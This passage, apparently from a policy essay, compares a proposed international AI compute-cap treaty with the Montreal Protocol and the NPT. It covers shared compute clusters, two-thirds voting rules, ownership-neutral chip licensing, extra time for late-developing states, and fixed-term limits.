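The $10 million would buy about 330 H100s at $30,000 each, if none of it were spent on buildings, power or staff. Those chips would need more than two years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The American licence for one Saudi company, Humain, covers the equivalent of up to 35,000 newer and more powerful chips.

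The machine from India is the most substantial gift of compute to a late-developing state. But India is itself a late-developing state with commercial interests, and the gift is not tied to a safety treaty. India's own programme shows that a public body can ration subsidised compute, though many of the chips have stood idle.

Pooling compute across borders raises harder questions about control. Speakers at a Duke University event in February 2026 thought countries could build shared clusters but worried about who would run them. Connerly (2026), in *Compute as Power*, lists unsettled questions, including membership, contributions, and who goes first when demand exceeds supply, and warns that the largest contributors might dictate the answers. The ozone fund's committee offers one solution, with seven seats each for developed and developing countries. Donors accepted that arrangement for a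 few hundred million dollars, but they might not for billions.

### Votes, owners and an end date

The London amendment also changed how members tighten existing limits. Previously, a change needed the support of countries accounting for at least half of the members' consumption, which gave the large users a veto. Since the amendment took effect, a change has needed two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. Once adopted, it binds every member without a new round of ratification. Developing countries have not used their vote to stop progress, and the members have brought several deadlines forward.

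The same rule in a compute treaty would stop the United States and China from lowering the threshold on their own. It would also let latecomers block a reduction that safety required, or demand payment for it. Delay would do more harm than it did for ozone, because algorithms improve so quickly. Drafters could let a technical body lower the threshold for a few months at a time and require both groups to approve anything longer. Scher and colleagues' draft includes a similar emergency power, but the United States and China would confirm the change, at least at first.

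An agreement could also respond to Brazilian companies' complaint about the November 2026 chip rule by basing licences on a data centre's security and the customers it serves, regardless of who owns it. The EU's AI Act already treats developers this way, applying the same threshold to French and American companies. For chips, the exporting government would lose the legal power it has over buyers with a parent company on its own territory, and would need inspections or chip tracking to compensate.

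Giving latecomers extra time also conflicts with equal treatment. If foreign companies in Brazil could use Brazil's extra years, an American laboratory could move its largest training runs there. If only Brazilian companies could use them, the treaty would again discriminate by ownership, this time against American companies. The phrase "basic domestic needs" in Article 5 suggests limiting the delay to models for domestic use, but that limit would be harder to enforce for AI because model weights are much easier to export than coolant.

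An end date would ease late-developing states' fear of permanent inferiority. Finke's proposal for fixed-term limits is the main AI example, and its main drawback is a race to train models as soon as the limits lapse. The NPT also began with a fixed term of 25 years. When its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the non-nuclear states gave up the chance to make further renewal depend on disarmament.

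The ozone fund runs in three-year periods, while the limits on chemicals have no end date. A compute treaty could instead have members renew the cap and the supply of chips together in a single vote. Latecomers could then refuse another term if the chips had not come. The leading states could also refuse, and they would be the ones ready to train large models once the cap lapsed.
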